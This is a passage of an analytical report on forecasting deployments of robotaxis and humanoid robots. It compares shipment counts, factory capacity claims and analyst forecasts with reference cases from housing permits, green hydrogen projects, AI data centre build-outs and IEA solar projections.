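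A count of parts is useful evidence about a fleet only if the part is specific to the product, because otherwise other buyers' purchases will swamp the signal. The part must also be scarce enough to be the binding constraint on the fleet, and someone must publish the count.

| Part | Specific to the product? | Scarce? | Publicly counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidars from Hesai and RoboSense | no | no sign of it | yes |
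| Waymo's own lidars | yes | unknown | no |
| Tesla's battery packs | unclear | yes, for Tesla's cars as a whole | no |
| Hesai's joint modules | mostly, but to one customer | unknown | yes |
| Base vans for the Ojai | yes | not in August 2026 | yes, from shipping records |

None of the five indicators has all three properties. The van comes closest, but the finished vans parked at Mesa showed that it wasn't scarce. A specific part that isn't scarce can rule out a high forecast but can't support one.

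A part made for only one product must end up in that product eventually, so its count can be used to forecast the total number built even if the part isn't scarce. Forecasting the number built by a particular date also requires knowing when the parts will be used, which the count indicates only if the part is scarce.

The first and third properties also rarely occur together. Waymo designs its own lidar and Unitree builds its own motors because these parts matter so much to their products, and a company that makes a part for itself has no reason to announce how many it makes. The parts that appear in suppliers' results are usually bought by many industries. Joint modules are an exception for now, because humanoid makers still buy some of their most specialised parts from companies that report every quarter. If a second large customer appears in Hesai's figures, or if RoboSense delivers the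 tens of thousands it expects, the combined count will start to reflect more than one robot maker. The results for the last quarter of 2026, due early in 2027, will be the first chance to check.

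## Humanoid robots: shipments, factory capacity and forecasts

Nobody can yet work out the number of humanoids from counts of parts, so forecasters rely on counts of finished robots. For 2025, Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments, according to Fortune. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gave about 16,000, and the market research firm IDC gave more than 18,000 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Morgan Stanley gave a range of 13,000 to 16,000, according to KrASIA's *China claims 90% of humanoid robot shipments*. The HRAA, a Chinese industry alliance, counted about 20,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to CNMRA.

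The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. Counterpoint Research counted 22,000, while GDN Online reported about 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reported nearly 25,000, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gave the HRAA's figure of more than 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reported a count of more than 40,000 from the Committee of 100, a second Chinese industry body.

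| Counter | Robots covered | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | world | over 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | world | – | about 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | world | about 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | world | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| HRAA | Chinese makers | about 20,000 | over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | Chinese makers | – | over 40,000 |

### Why the counts differ

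Omdia reports 13,000 robots shipped, and Counterpoint reports 16,000 installed. The different terms don't explain the gap, because robots ship before they are installed, so the installed count should be smaller. Counterpoint also forecasts more than 50,000 shipments in 2026 and describes this as 210% growth, which is correct only if the starting point is its 16,000 installations. It therefore seems to use "shipped" and "installed" for the same series.

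The firms must therefore be counting different robots. Counterpoint credited Tesla with about 800 Optimus robots, nearly 5% of its 2025 total, while Omdia credited it with a few hundred at most. Tesla doesn't sell Optimus to the public, so a firm that counts only sales would leave out the robots Tesla keeps for itself. The counts for Leju also differ, with about 800 robots in Counterpoint's and more than 2,000 in the HRAA's.

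There is also no agreed minimum size or ability for a humanoid. The Chinese maker Noetix sells one for less than $1,600, and the HRAA counts more than 1,000 Noetix robots. UBTech calls a robot a full-size humanoid only if it is over 160 cm tall and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled. It sold 1,079 of these in 2025 for a total of 820 million yuan, or about $109,000 each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. The reported growth of 35,866% implies it sold three in 2024.

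Company revenue provides a partial check. AgiBot's co-founder put revenue for the first half of 2026 at close to 2 billion yuan, after 1.05 billion in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's shipment figures then give the same revenue per robot in both periods, about $31,000:

```
2025               1.05 billion yuan ÷ 5,100 robots  ≈ 206,000 yuan
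first half 2026    2.0 billion yuan ÷ 9,700 robots   ≈ 206,000 yuan
```

Such a close match is partly luck, since the inputs are rounded. But if AgiBot had overstated its 2026 shipments, revenue per robot would probably have dropped.

Unitree's revenue fits Counterpoint's shipment data less well. Unitree reported revenue of 1.817 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, when Counterpoint's data imply it shipped about 11,200 humanoids. That is about $24,000 per humanoid, but Unitree also sells many four-legged robots, so the average humanoid price must have been lower. CnTechPost reported in May that its humanoids sold for about $25,000 on average. Either the price has fallen or Counterpoint's count is too high. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,900 Unitree humanoids in the first half, over 1,000 fewer than Counterpoint.

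Because the definitions differ, a growth rate makes sense only within one firm's series. Comparing Omdia's 2025 figure with the Committee of 100's figure for early 2026 would suggest that shipments had tripled in half the time, but much of that increase would come from the change of source.

### The third quarter

Counterpoint's series is the easiest to follow because it runs through September. The firm counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The estimates below multiply those totals by each maker's market share.

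| Maker | Average quarter in the first half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 4,850 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 3,500 | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 480 | 3,200 |
| Galbot | 550 | 800 |
| All others | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Total | 11,000 | 16,000 |

Third-quarter shipments were about 45% higher than the quarterly average for the first half, and UBTech accounted for more than half of the increase. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped slightly fewer robots than before. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the worldwide total for 2026 will be about 54,000 humanoids.

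### What buyers do with them

Most of the robots in the first half went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Service and guidance, which includes robots that greet visitors or help customers in shops, was the next largest category, at about 19%. Factories and warehouses together received 18%, or about 4,000 robots.

Industrial humanoids account for a larger share of revenue than of units because they cost more. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* attributed 17% of 2025 sales revenue to manufacturing and 6% to logistics. IDC found that more than 85% of the humanoids in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

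TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it puts industrial and commercial uses above 70% of shipments in the first half. Both can be true only if "commercial" includes a lot of entertainment, such as renting out dancing robots. A reader could easily take the 70% to mean robots doing useful labour.

Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in shipments in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Gasgoo reported that more than 300 AgiBot robots had worked as performers and guides at the Chimelong theme park in Hengqin since 24 September. Infox.ru reported that Chimelong's Chinese parks could have close to 1,000 by the end of the year, so a single customer could account for almost 2% of the year's shipments. AgiBot also placed 100 robots in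 ASDA stores as shopping guides.

Some robots are in regular use. AgiBot's G2 inspects tablets on a production line at Longcheer's factory in Nanchang, at the pace the factory sets. Galbot's project with the delivery company Meituan to use robots in pharmacies has moved from a pilot to normal operation. But Ethan Qi, associate director at Counterpoint, said humanoid use in industry, warehouses and logistics was still mostly experimental. The firm expects wider use in these areas in the first half of 2027.

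Shipments measure sales better than labour, because the buyer still has to set a robot up, train it for a task and keep it running, and may give up at any of these steps. Gasgoo reported that the ASDA robots work more than ten hours a day, but nobody publishes working hours for the tens of thousands of other robots. Of the robots shipped to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, at most the 4,000 above are at work, and most of those were in trials.

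### Three forecasts for one year

Morgan Stanley began 2026 forecasting that China would sell 14,000 humanoids that year. It raised the forecast to 28,000 in January and to 50,000 on 23 June. Its figures count only external sales, excluding prototypes, robots on trial before an order and robots that makers use themselves, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*.

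The bank described 28,000 as growth of 133%, which implies sales of about 12,000 in 2025. The original forecast therefore assumed growth of only 17%, although the industry's sales had just multiplied several times over. That was a poor forecast even on the evidence available at the time. Counterpoint counted about 5,600 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2025 and 10,400 in the second. If shipments had stayed at the second-half rate, they would have totaled nearly 21,000 worldwide in 2026. If they had kept growing by the same ratio every half year, the total would have been about 55,000, very close to what now looks likely.

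tech360.tv's *China Humanoid Robot Sales Forecast Doubles Amid Falling Production Costs* attributes the January increase to lower costs from cheaper materials, and Chang's *China leads the humanoid robot supply chain* adds faster mass production. Longport reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts visited manufacturers from 26 to 28 January. It names three robot makers, Fourier, Kepler and MagicBot, but not AgiBot or Unitree, which together shipped well over half of the world's humanoids.

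By June Morgan Stanley was citing commercial adoption, government policy and feedback from the supply chain as reasons for its higher forecast. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) reported that the bank's analysts saw early demand in factories, logistics sites, unmanned shops and interactive services. Nearly halfway through the year, makers had already shipped around 20,000 robots.

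#### What a factory count would have given

AgiBot publicizes its production milestones, so outsiders had a count to use. AgiBot announced its 5,000th mass-produced robot in December 2025, and AgiBot announced the 10,000th on 30 March 2026. It had taken three years to build the first 5,000 and less than four months to build the next. A forecaster could have scaled this up to the whole industry using AgiBot's 2025 market share:

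```
AgiBot's output, December to 30 March    5,000 in 3 to 4 months
the same rate for a year                 15,000 to 20,000
÷ AgiBot's share in 2025 (32%)           47,000 to 62,500 worldwide
```

That range came almost three months before the bank revised its forecast, and it includes both the bank's June forecast and the likely outcome. In early June, Fortune was still reporting the forecast of 28,000. At its March rate, AgiBot alone would have supplied more than half of that.

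The weakest input is AgiBot's market share, which rose to 43% in the first half and fell to 29% in the third quarter. At 43%, the same calculation gives 35,000 to 46,500, still far above 28,000 but below the likely outcome. The method also worked partly by luck, because AgiBot's shipments then levelled off while UBTech's jumped. A forecaster who watched only AgiBot's factory would have missed the source of most of the third quarter's growth.

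A buildup of unsold stock, like the one at Waymo's lot in Mesa, doesn't seem to have distorted AgiBot's production count. AgiBot's total production reached 20,000 by September, so it built about 15,000 robots after the December milestone. Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 between January and September. However, Counterpoint's numbers probably depend on what AgiBot tells it, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

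The June forecast of 50,000 was about right if "China's shipments" means humanoids built by Chinese makers, but too high if it means humanoids sold in China. Chinese makers built about 97% of the humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's count, and 97% of 54,000 is about 52,000. IDC put China at about 78% of the world total, which probably describes where buyers are. At that share, sales within China would be about 42,000. The two earlier forecasts were too low in either case, because Chinese makers had already shipped about 37,000 humanoids by the end of September.

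### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

Analysts made long-range humanoid forecasts before there were many robots to count. Du and Isayama (2024), in *Humanoid Robot*, raised Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2035 to 1.4 million robots a year, four times the bank's forecast a year earlier. They wrote that progress in AI had surprised them most. Google had shown models that turn camera images and spoken commands into robot movements, and Tesla had released a video of its second Optimus nine months after the first. The cost of the parts for a high-end humanoid had also fallen from about $250,000 to $150,000 in a year, at least twice as fast as they had expected.

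The bank checked its forecast against potential demand. If robots replaced 5% to 15% of workers in car manufacturing and several dangerous occupations, the world would need 1.1 to 3.5 million robots. This is the usual market-size method, which relies on an assumed share. Sales data could not have prompted the fourfold increase in the forecast because hardly any robots had been sold. In the bank's earlier pessimistic scenario, companies left the market by 2028. In the new one, mass production of high-end robots was delayed by two years.

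Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) forecast more than 250,000 shipments in 2030, almost all for industry. That total now looks achievable, but the industrial share looks doubtful. The bank also estimated that a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. Unitree's average price of $25,000, at the gross margin of roughly 60% that CnTechPost gave, implies a cost of about $10,000. The robots that sold were much cheaper than the ones Goldman Sachs had in mind, and their buyers mostly wanted them for non-industrial uses.

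Omdia's forecast was the most cautious, and shipments have already passed it. *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030, with growth of 83% a year from 2024, which implies about 1,000 in 2024. By Omdia's own count, annual shipments passed 10,000 in 2025, two years early. By Counterpoint's count, shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, more than four years early.

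Newer forecasts for 2030 are much higher. The last column gives the yearly growth needed to reach each forecast from 54,000 in 2026. The two Morgan Stanley rows start from its own 2026 forecast instead.

| Forecaster | Published | Covers | Shipments in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | July 2024 | world | 38,000 | already passed |
| Goldman Sachs | early 2024 | world | over 250,000 | 47% |
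| Morgan Stanley | before June 2026 | China | 262,000 | 75% |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | China | 446,000 | 73% |
| Smart Analytics Global | August 2026 | world | about 500,000 | 74% |
| IDC | April 2026 | world | over 510,000 | 75% |
| IDC | October 2026 | world | over 750,000 | 93% |

Morgan Stanley raised its 2030 forecast by 70% in June, but the implied growth rate hardly changed, assuming the earlier forecast was paired with the 2026 shipment figure of 28,000. Much of the increase therefore comes from a higher 2026 figure, and a disappointing 2027 would lower the 2030 forecast in the same way. The Next Web similarly noted that a figure doubling twice in six months can fall just as fast.

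### Capacity that makers announce

IDC expected several leading makers to be able to build tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026. An individual company's output often differs greatly from the announced figure.

| Maker | Announced capacity or target | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics | over 10,000 a year, announced in 2023 | a few hundred at most in 2025 |
| Figure AI | up to 12,000 a year, announced in 2025 | a few hundred at most in 2025 |
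| Tesla | 1 million a year at Fremont | under 800 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| UBTech | 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026 | about 4,100 humanoids of all models by September |
| AgiBot | 10 billion yuan of revenue by 2027 | about 14,300 robots by September 2026 |
| Unitree | – | about 11,200 robots by September 2026 |

Agility, an American company that makes a two-legged warehouse robot, rarely appears in shipment rankings, so its output has to be inferred. In Omdia's ranking of 2025 shipments, the top six makers were all Chinese, and Figure AI, also American, came seventh with a few hundred robots or fewer. Agility therefore ranked eighth at best and shipped no more than Figure. Both companies used at most a few per cent of their announced capacity that year, although Figure's line was new.

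UBTech raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its industrial robot, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Its total shipments are close to 5,000, but Infox.ru attributed its recent growth to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors, so many of the 3,200 robots it shipped in the third quarter were probably not Walkers. Comparing total shipments with the Walker S target would therefore overstate the company's progress toward it.

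At 206,000 yuan per robot, AgiBot would need to sell about 48,500 robots a year to reach its revenue target of 10 billion yuan. Its third-quarter pace is equivalent to roughly 18,400 a year, so it would have to sell 2.6 times as many or earn more from software and services.

Chinese makers' output is much closer to their stated plans than Tesla's or Figure's. But more than 150 Chinese firms are competing for buyers, and only a minority of those buyers were satisfied with their robots, according to The Next Web. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley warned of long-run excess capacity. If the bank is right, factory counts will overstate sales, as they did with Waymo's finished vans.

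### From the Model S to Optimus

Tesla's Fremont plant gave outsiders a line conversion they could follow almost week by week.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Musk announces the end of the Model S and Model X | late January 2026 |
| The last cars leave the line | 9 May 2026 |
| Workers finish removing the old line, in 46 days | about 24 June 2026 |
| Musk posts a photograph from the Optimus line | 1 July 2026 |
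| Small-scale production due to start | late July to August 2026 |
| Large-scale production due at a bigger plant in Texas | about summer 2027 |

The new equipment includes a production line bought in Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other parts, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press. It estimated that removing the old line and installing the new one would take about four months. Fewer than two months passed between the last car and Musk's photograph, so either Tesla started some of the work while it was still building cars or the estimate is wrong. 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026) described a Tesla video that shows workers laying steel reinforcement after the demolition. The floor can't hold machinery at that stage, so the plant may have been less ready in early July than the photograph suggested.

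Someone who followed these steps could have forecast the start of production fairly well, six or seven months after the announcement, but not the volume. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk warned on 1 July that early output would be very slow because everything about it was new. He also called the early production rate impossible to predict.

Tesla's target of a million robots a year would have been a badly misleading guide to 2026 output. A line that started in August and ran at full nameplate capacity would have made more than 400,000 robots by December, about eight times the world's likely shipments for the year. Counterpoint ranked Galbot fifth in the third quarter with about 800 robots, and Tesla was not in the top five, so Tesla's total was at most about 800. That is less than 0.4% of a quarter's output at a million a year. The line was due to start after the quarter had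 begun, so the third-quarter total can be used to judge the target as a forecast for 2026, but not yet to judge the line itself.

Tesla's sales plans for the robot also suggest a slow start. The Next Web reported that Tesla plans no public sales until the end of 2027, so any Optimus robots built in Fremont before then will mostly work for Tesla. Counts that include only external sales, such as Morgan Stanley's, will exclude those robots.

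### Why these forecasts were too low

IHS's forecasts for self-driving cars in 2025 were between 35 and 150 times too high. Morgan Stanley's first humanoid forecast for 2026 will probably be between three and four times too low, and the level Omdia forecast for 2030 was reached more than four years early. Only analysts made forecasts that were too low. The American humanoid makers overpromised, much as robotaxi companies had.

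Government support is one possible explanation. Beijing has made embodied AI a priority for the next five years, told local governments to provide startups with land and offices, and ordered banks to lend on easy terms. These measures help makers build robots but don't oblige anyone to buy them. Subsidies for buyers were still a prospect when Morgan Stanley discussed them, as Ma reports in *China bets on bots*. The HRAA estimates that foreign customers, who get no such help, bought about 30% of Chinese humanoids in 2025. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of its revenue. Cheap land and loans may have contributed to that profit, but Unitree was not selling robots at a loss to raise its sales numbers.

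Low prices may also explain some of the growth in shipments, but not for every maker. Unitree's humanoid shipments in nine months of 2026 were about 2.6 times Counterpoint's figure for all of 2025, while its total revenue rose only 56% from the same months a year earlier. Either lower prices or weak sales of its four-legged robots could explain the difference. AgiBot shipped nearly twice as many robots in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, with no change in revenue per robot.

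Sales to robot developers and exhibitors are the best explanation. Universities can do research on robots that fall over, and theme parks can use robots that only dance. Investors had put 73.5 billion yuan into Chinese robotics and embodied AI by the end of 2025, according to a government report cited by Global Times. At AgiBot's average revenue per robot, all 13,000 humanoids in Omdia's count for that year would have cost less than 4% of that sum. The investment could easily have paid for robots used to produce training data for later robots. Demand from developers might not last, because they are buying in the hope that useful robots will follow.

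Humanoid forecasts underestimated early buyers, but robotaxis had no comparable buyers. Humanoid counts include every robot shipped, while robotaxi counts include only vehicles with working software and a permit. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis would have looked far less wrong if the count had included every car delivered, whether or not it could drive itself.

A forecast can be too low for total shipments but too high for industrial robots. If factories and warehouses keep taking 18% of humanoids, they will receive about 9,700 in 2026, and a forecast of 14,000 industrial robots would have been more than 40% too high. In January Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Even if total shipments stay at the third-quarter rate, that share would be about 46,000 industrial robots, nearly five times the 2026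 estimate.

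## What industries with longer records show

Robotaxis and humanoid robots offer too few cases to tell whether a forecasting method is good or just lucky. Homes, energy projects and AI data centres also pass through stages that outsiders can count, and there are far more of them.

### Permits, starts and completions of American homes

The US Census Bureau surveys local permit offices each month to estimate how many homes they have authorised. For a sample of those permits, its staff interview builders to learn when construction began and ended. In some areas that don't require permits, they drive the roads looking for new houses. The table converts the 2022 gaps in the Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions* into homes per 100 authorised that year.

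| Per 100 homes authorised in 2022 | Single-family | Multifamily | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started that year | 103 | 79 | 93 |
| Completed that year | 105 | 53 | 83 |

In the multifamily column, completions fall short of authorisations by nearly half, mostly because of delays rather than apartments never being built. Almost all of the difference between apartments started and completed came from a rise in the number under construction, much like a growing lot of converted vans. Across all homes, other changes between start and completion, including abandoned buildings, added up to a net gain of 0.3%.

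More homes drop out before construction begins. Abandoned plans, design changes and misfiled permits removed a net 3.4% of all authorised homes in 2022. The figure for apartments alone was 12.4%, but that includes townhouses that permit offices had listed as multifamily and the bureau reclassified as single-family. This reclassification helps explain why single-family starts exceed permits.

The delays are short and stable for houses. The home builders' trade association, NAHB, reports in *Housing Starts and Building Permits* that builders start nearly half of single-family homes in the month they get the permit and more than 90% within two months. A house then takes roughly seven months to build, while a large apartment block often takes more than a year. Using 2022's apartment permits to forecast that year's completions would have given a figure 87% too high, mostly because it assumes the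 wrong lead time.

Completions can also exceed starts, and starts can exceed permits. In January 2026, permits ran at 1.38 million a year, starts at 1.49 million and completions at 1.53 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Construction, January 2026* (2026). Many of the homes completed that month had permits from a busier period. To avoid mixing periods, the bureau also tracks each month's permits as a group and publishes the share that builders have started in each later month (*Starts Rates*). Little and Graves recommended the same approach for queues.

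### Hydrogen plants that did not open on time

Energy companies announce plants years ahead, as robotaxi companies announce fleets. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) studied plants that use renewable electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It tracked 190 projects due to open in 2023 through three yearly editions of an International Energy Agency (IEA) database, and found that only 0.3 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity was running.

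| Announcements made by | Capacity due in 2023 | Announced ÷ finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.3 GW | 14 |
| 2022 | 2.6 GW | 9 |
| 2023 | 1.0 GW | 3 |

The announced total became more accurate as the date approached, mainly because companies postponed projects. Of the capacity that companies were still promising in 2022 for 2023, 3% opened on time, 76% was late and 21% had disappeared from the database, which doesn't necessarily mean it was cancelled.

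Projects without a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money, almost never opened on time. Those that had reached that point or begun construction by 2022 did better, but only 8% of their capacity met the 2023 date. Counting only these later-stage projects would still have given a forecast about 12 times too high. The category is fairly broad, though, since it combines half-built plants with plants that had only a signed budget.

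Some of the delay may be specific to those years, when the pandemic disrupted supply chains, European energy prices surged and interest rates rose. The two researchers also point to lasting causes, including rising equipment costs, late subsidies and a lack of customers willing to sign contracts. The lack of customers is the closest parallel to Waymo's 2018 vehicle orders, because in both cases the supplier could have built more than buyers had use for.

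### AI data centres seen from above

An AI data centre gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The research group Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and uses this to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. Its *Methodology* reports that these estimates were between 77% and 118% of the values implied by other evidence, such as the number of chips on site. The group had tuned its model on some of that evidence, so errors at a new site could be larger. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

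In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (4 November 2025), Epoch AI forecast the month in 2026 when each of five American sites would pass 1 GW, enough power for about a million homes. It based these forecasts, which can now be checked, on construction progress and on documents such as permits.

The forecasts cover power for the whole facility, but Epoch AI's newer figures cover only the computing equipment (IT power), so comparing them requires a conversion. Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The estimates below for Microsoft and Meta use both multipliers. The IT figures come from Epoch AI's latest list, which calls the Fayetteville site Fairwater Atlanta.

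| Data centre | Forecast to pass 1 GW | IT power, late 2026 | Whole facility | Passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW | February or March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | 1,246 MW | about 1,740 MW | April to June |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March, "borderline" | 636 MW | 760 to 890 MW | not yet |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 676 MW | 810 to 950 MW | not yet |
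| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | July | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW | by early November |

None of the five was early. Three were between one and four months late, and the other two were still short of the mark at least six months after the forecast date. The timing for Colossus 2 comes from the dated satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026):

```
13 January     239 MW × 1.4  ≈   335 MW
6 April        490 MW × 1.4  ≈   690 MW
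15 June        946 MW × 1.4  ≈ 1,320 MW
```

The New Carlisle date is less direct because it comes from Epoch AI's June timeline of computing capacity. Capacity at the site rose by almost half between 9 February and 23 March. At the site's present ratio of power to computing, the March figure corresponds to just over 1 GW.

In at least one case, the forecasts were much more accurate than the owner's account. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but the images showed cooling for about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site reached 1 GW three to five months later.

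Epoch AI also judges its own forecasts here, and it has had to correct its estimates of current capacity. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it had expected Abilene to have 600 MW running by 1 April, but a post from Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running three weeks after that date. Images can show that a building has cooling equipment, but not whether its computers are running. Epoch AI then moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November, and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site at full size on 6 November. The November forecast looks accurate at six months' range, but the recorded date may be the scheduled one, kept because no new evidence contradicted it.

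Prometheus is the worst case. In April Epoch AI dropped several buildings from its definition of the site, so the forecast and the outcome don't measure quite the same thing. The June timeline's count of running capacity was also too high. It showed 1.4 times as much computing capacity running there in May as Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) gave in October.

Epoch AI uses a measured lead time to estimate when a data center will start operating. It assumes the first computers will be working 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't yet visible (Epoch AI's data on construction speeds). The sites it tracked in 2025 took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

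#### Announced data centres

Data centre developers announced far more capacity than they were building. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to finish 140 data centres that year, with 16 GW of demand. The firm expected 30% to 50% of them to be late or never built (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Only 5 GW was under construction at the time. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, and a record of nearly 6 GW came online in 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*).

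Sightline's forecast still looks high given its own count. If the late projects were of average size, 8 to 11 GW would open on time. For the forecast to hold, at least 3 GW with no visible construction in February would have to be finished by December, which is possible only if construction goes far faster than usual.

SynMax, which sells forecasts based on satellite images, also estimated that about 40% of American data centers due in 2026 were at risk of delay, and the companies involved denied it (Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*). SynMax claims that the construction milestones it observes predict opening dates better than permits or press releases do (*How accurate is our data center forecasting*). That is plausible, but SynMax is judging its own product.

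The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the reported delays to data centers are mostly classification errors. Many announced projects have no financing, grid study or equipment orders, so it never expected them in 2026 and puts them in 2028 or later. It thinks the serious projects are running much closer to schedule than the headlines imply. Both sides discard the raw total of announcements but disagree about what counts as a delay. Developers with real projects also miss their dates. QTS, which publishes the status of its sites, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction after its promised date of the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

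### Trends against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested trend forecasts on the costs of six energy technologies. They compared experts' past forecasts for 2019 with what four simple models would have predicted from the data available at the time. Some of the models used a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, proposed in 1936, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

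The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges also contained the actual cost much more often, because the experts had been overconfident. Both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers warned against generalising from so few technologies over at most ten years (CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*).

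Simple trends also have predictable errors. Farmer and Lafond (2016) made forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies and found that the errors grew with the horizon in much the same way for all of them. Forecasters can therefore give a realistic range when they extend a cost trend. The records for robotaxis and humanoid robots are still too short to do that, and both studies concern prices, which usually move more smoothly than the number of machines in use.

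Expert judgement can be useful, depending on the question. In 2024, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each needs customising, then converted the ratings into expected cost declines. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. The robotaxi equivalent would be to ask an engineer how much of the system has to change for a new city, and use counts to forecast the date of large-scale service.

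#### The IEA's solar projections

The IEA's solar projections have long been too low. In 2000 it projected 18 GW of solar panels worldwide by 2020, an amount the industry later installed in a single year (Energy Bulletin). Its main scenario in 2018 projected 90 GW of new solar a year by 2035 (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018)). By October 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 GW of new solar in 2025, more than six times as much and ten years sooner.

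Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA repeated the error. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match a good count of the latest installations, but then projected that yearly installations would stay roughly flat. The same assumption would have made a humanoid forecast for 2026 far too low.

The IEA said in its defence that its scenarios show what happens under given policies and are not forecasts (pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020)). Analysts who sell forecasts were also too low, though by less. BloombergNEF's 2019 range for 2021 was 124–157 GW, which it later raised to 160–209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. However, a review of every edition of the IEA's main report from 1993 to 2022 found its projections of total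 energy demand largely accurate (pv magazine). Total demand changes slowly, so a method that assumes little change suits it.

The IEA's current projection is flat again. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports about 3,600 GW of growth between 2025 and 2030, which is 600 to 720 GW a year depending on whether the total includes both end years. The agency could be right this time, since it cites slowdowns in China and the United States, and no market grows exponentially forever.

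### How far robotaxis and humanoids resemble them

Of the comparison industries, housing makes physical counts look most reliable, and more reliable than they are for robotaxis. A finished house needs no new software approval before somebody can move in, so almost every home that builders start ends up in use. Waymo's vans can wait months after conversion before entering service. Housing also has no equivalent of Cruise's sudden shutdown. Data centres are closer to robotaxis because a completed building still needs chips, power and testing, and their forecasts slipped by months even when the construction was visible.

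Lead times can be measured in all these industries, but the Census Bureau can draw on thousands of permits a month. Any estimate of Waymo's delay between converting a vehicle and putting it into service comes from very few vehicle models, and the next model may have a different delay.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest a reason solar beat its forecasts while hydrogen missed its targets. Solar panels are small and identical, so factories can mass-produce them, whereas much of a hydrogen plant has to be designed for its site. Humanoids sold to laboratories or theme parks resemble solar panels in this respect, and their early forecasts were also too low. Robotaxis are mass-produced too, but operators have to prepare each city separately, and most company targets were too high. By this analogy, industrial humanoids would be closer to hydrogen, because somebody has to fit each robot to a particular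 job in its factory.

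## Scoring the forecasts side by side

The earlier forecasts had different targets and dates, so their errors aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison gives every method the same question and only the facts available on the forecast date. Three targets have enough evidence for this: Waymo's fleet in early 2022, Waymo's fleet in April 2026 and global humanoid robot shipments in 2026.

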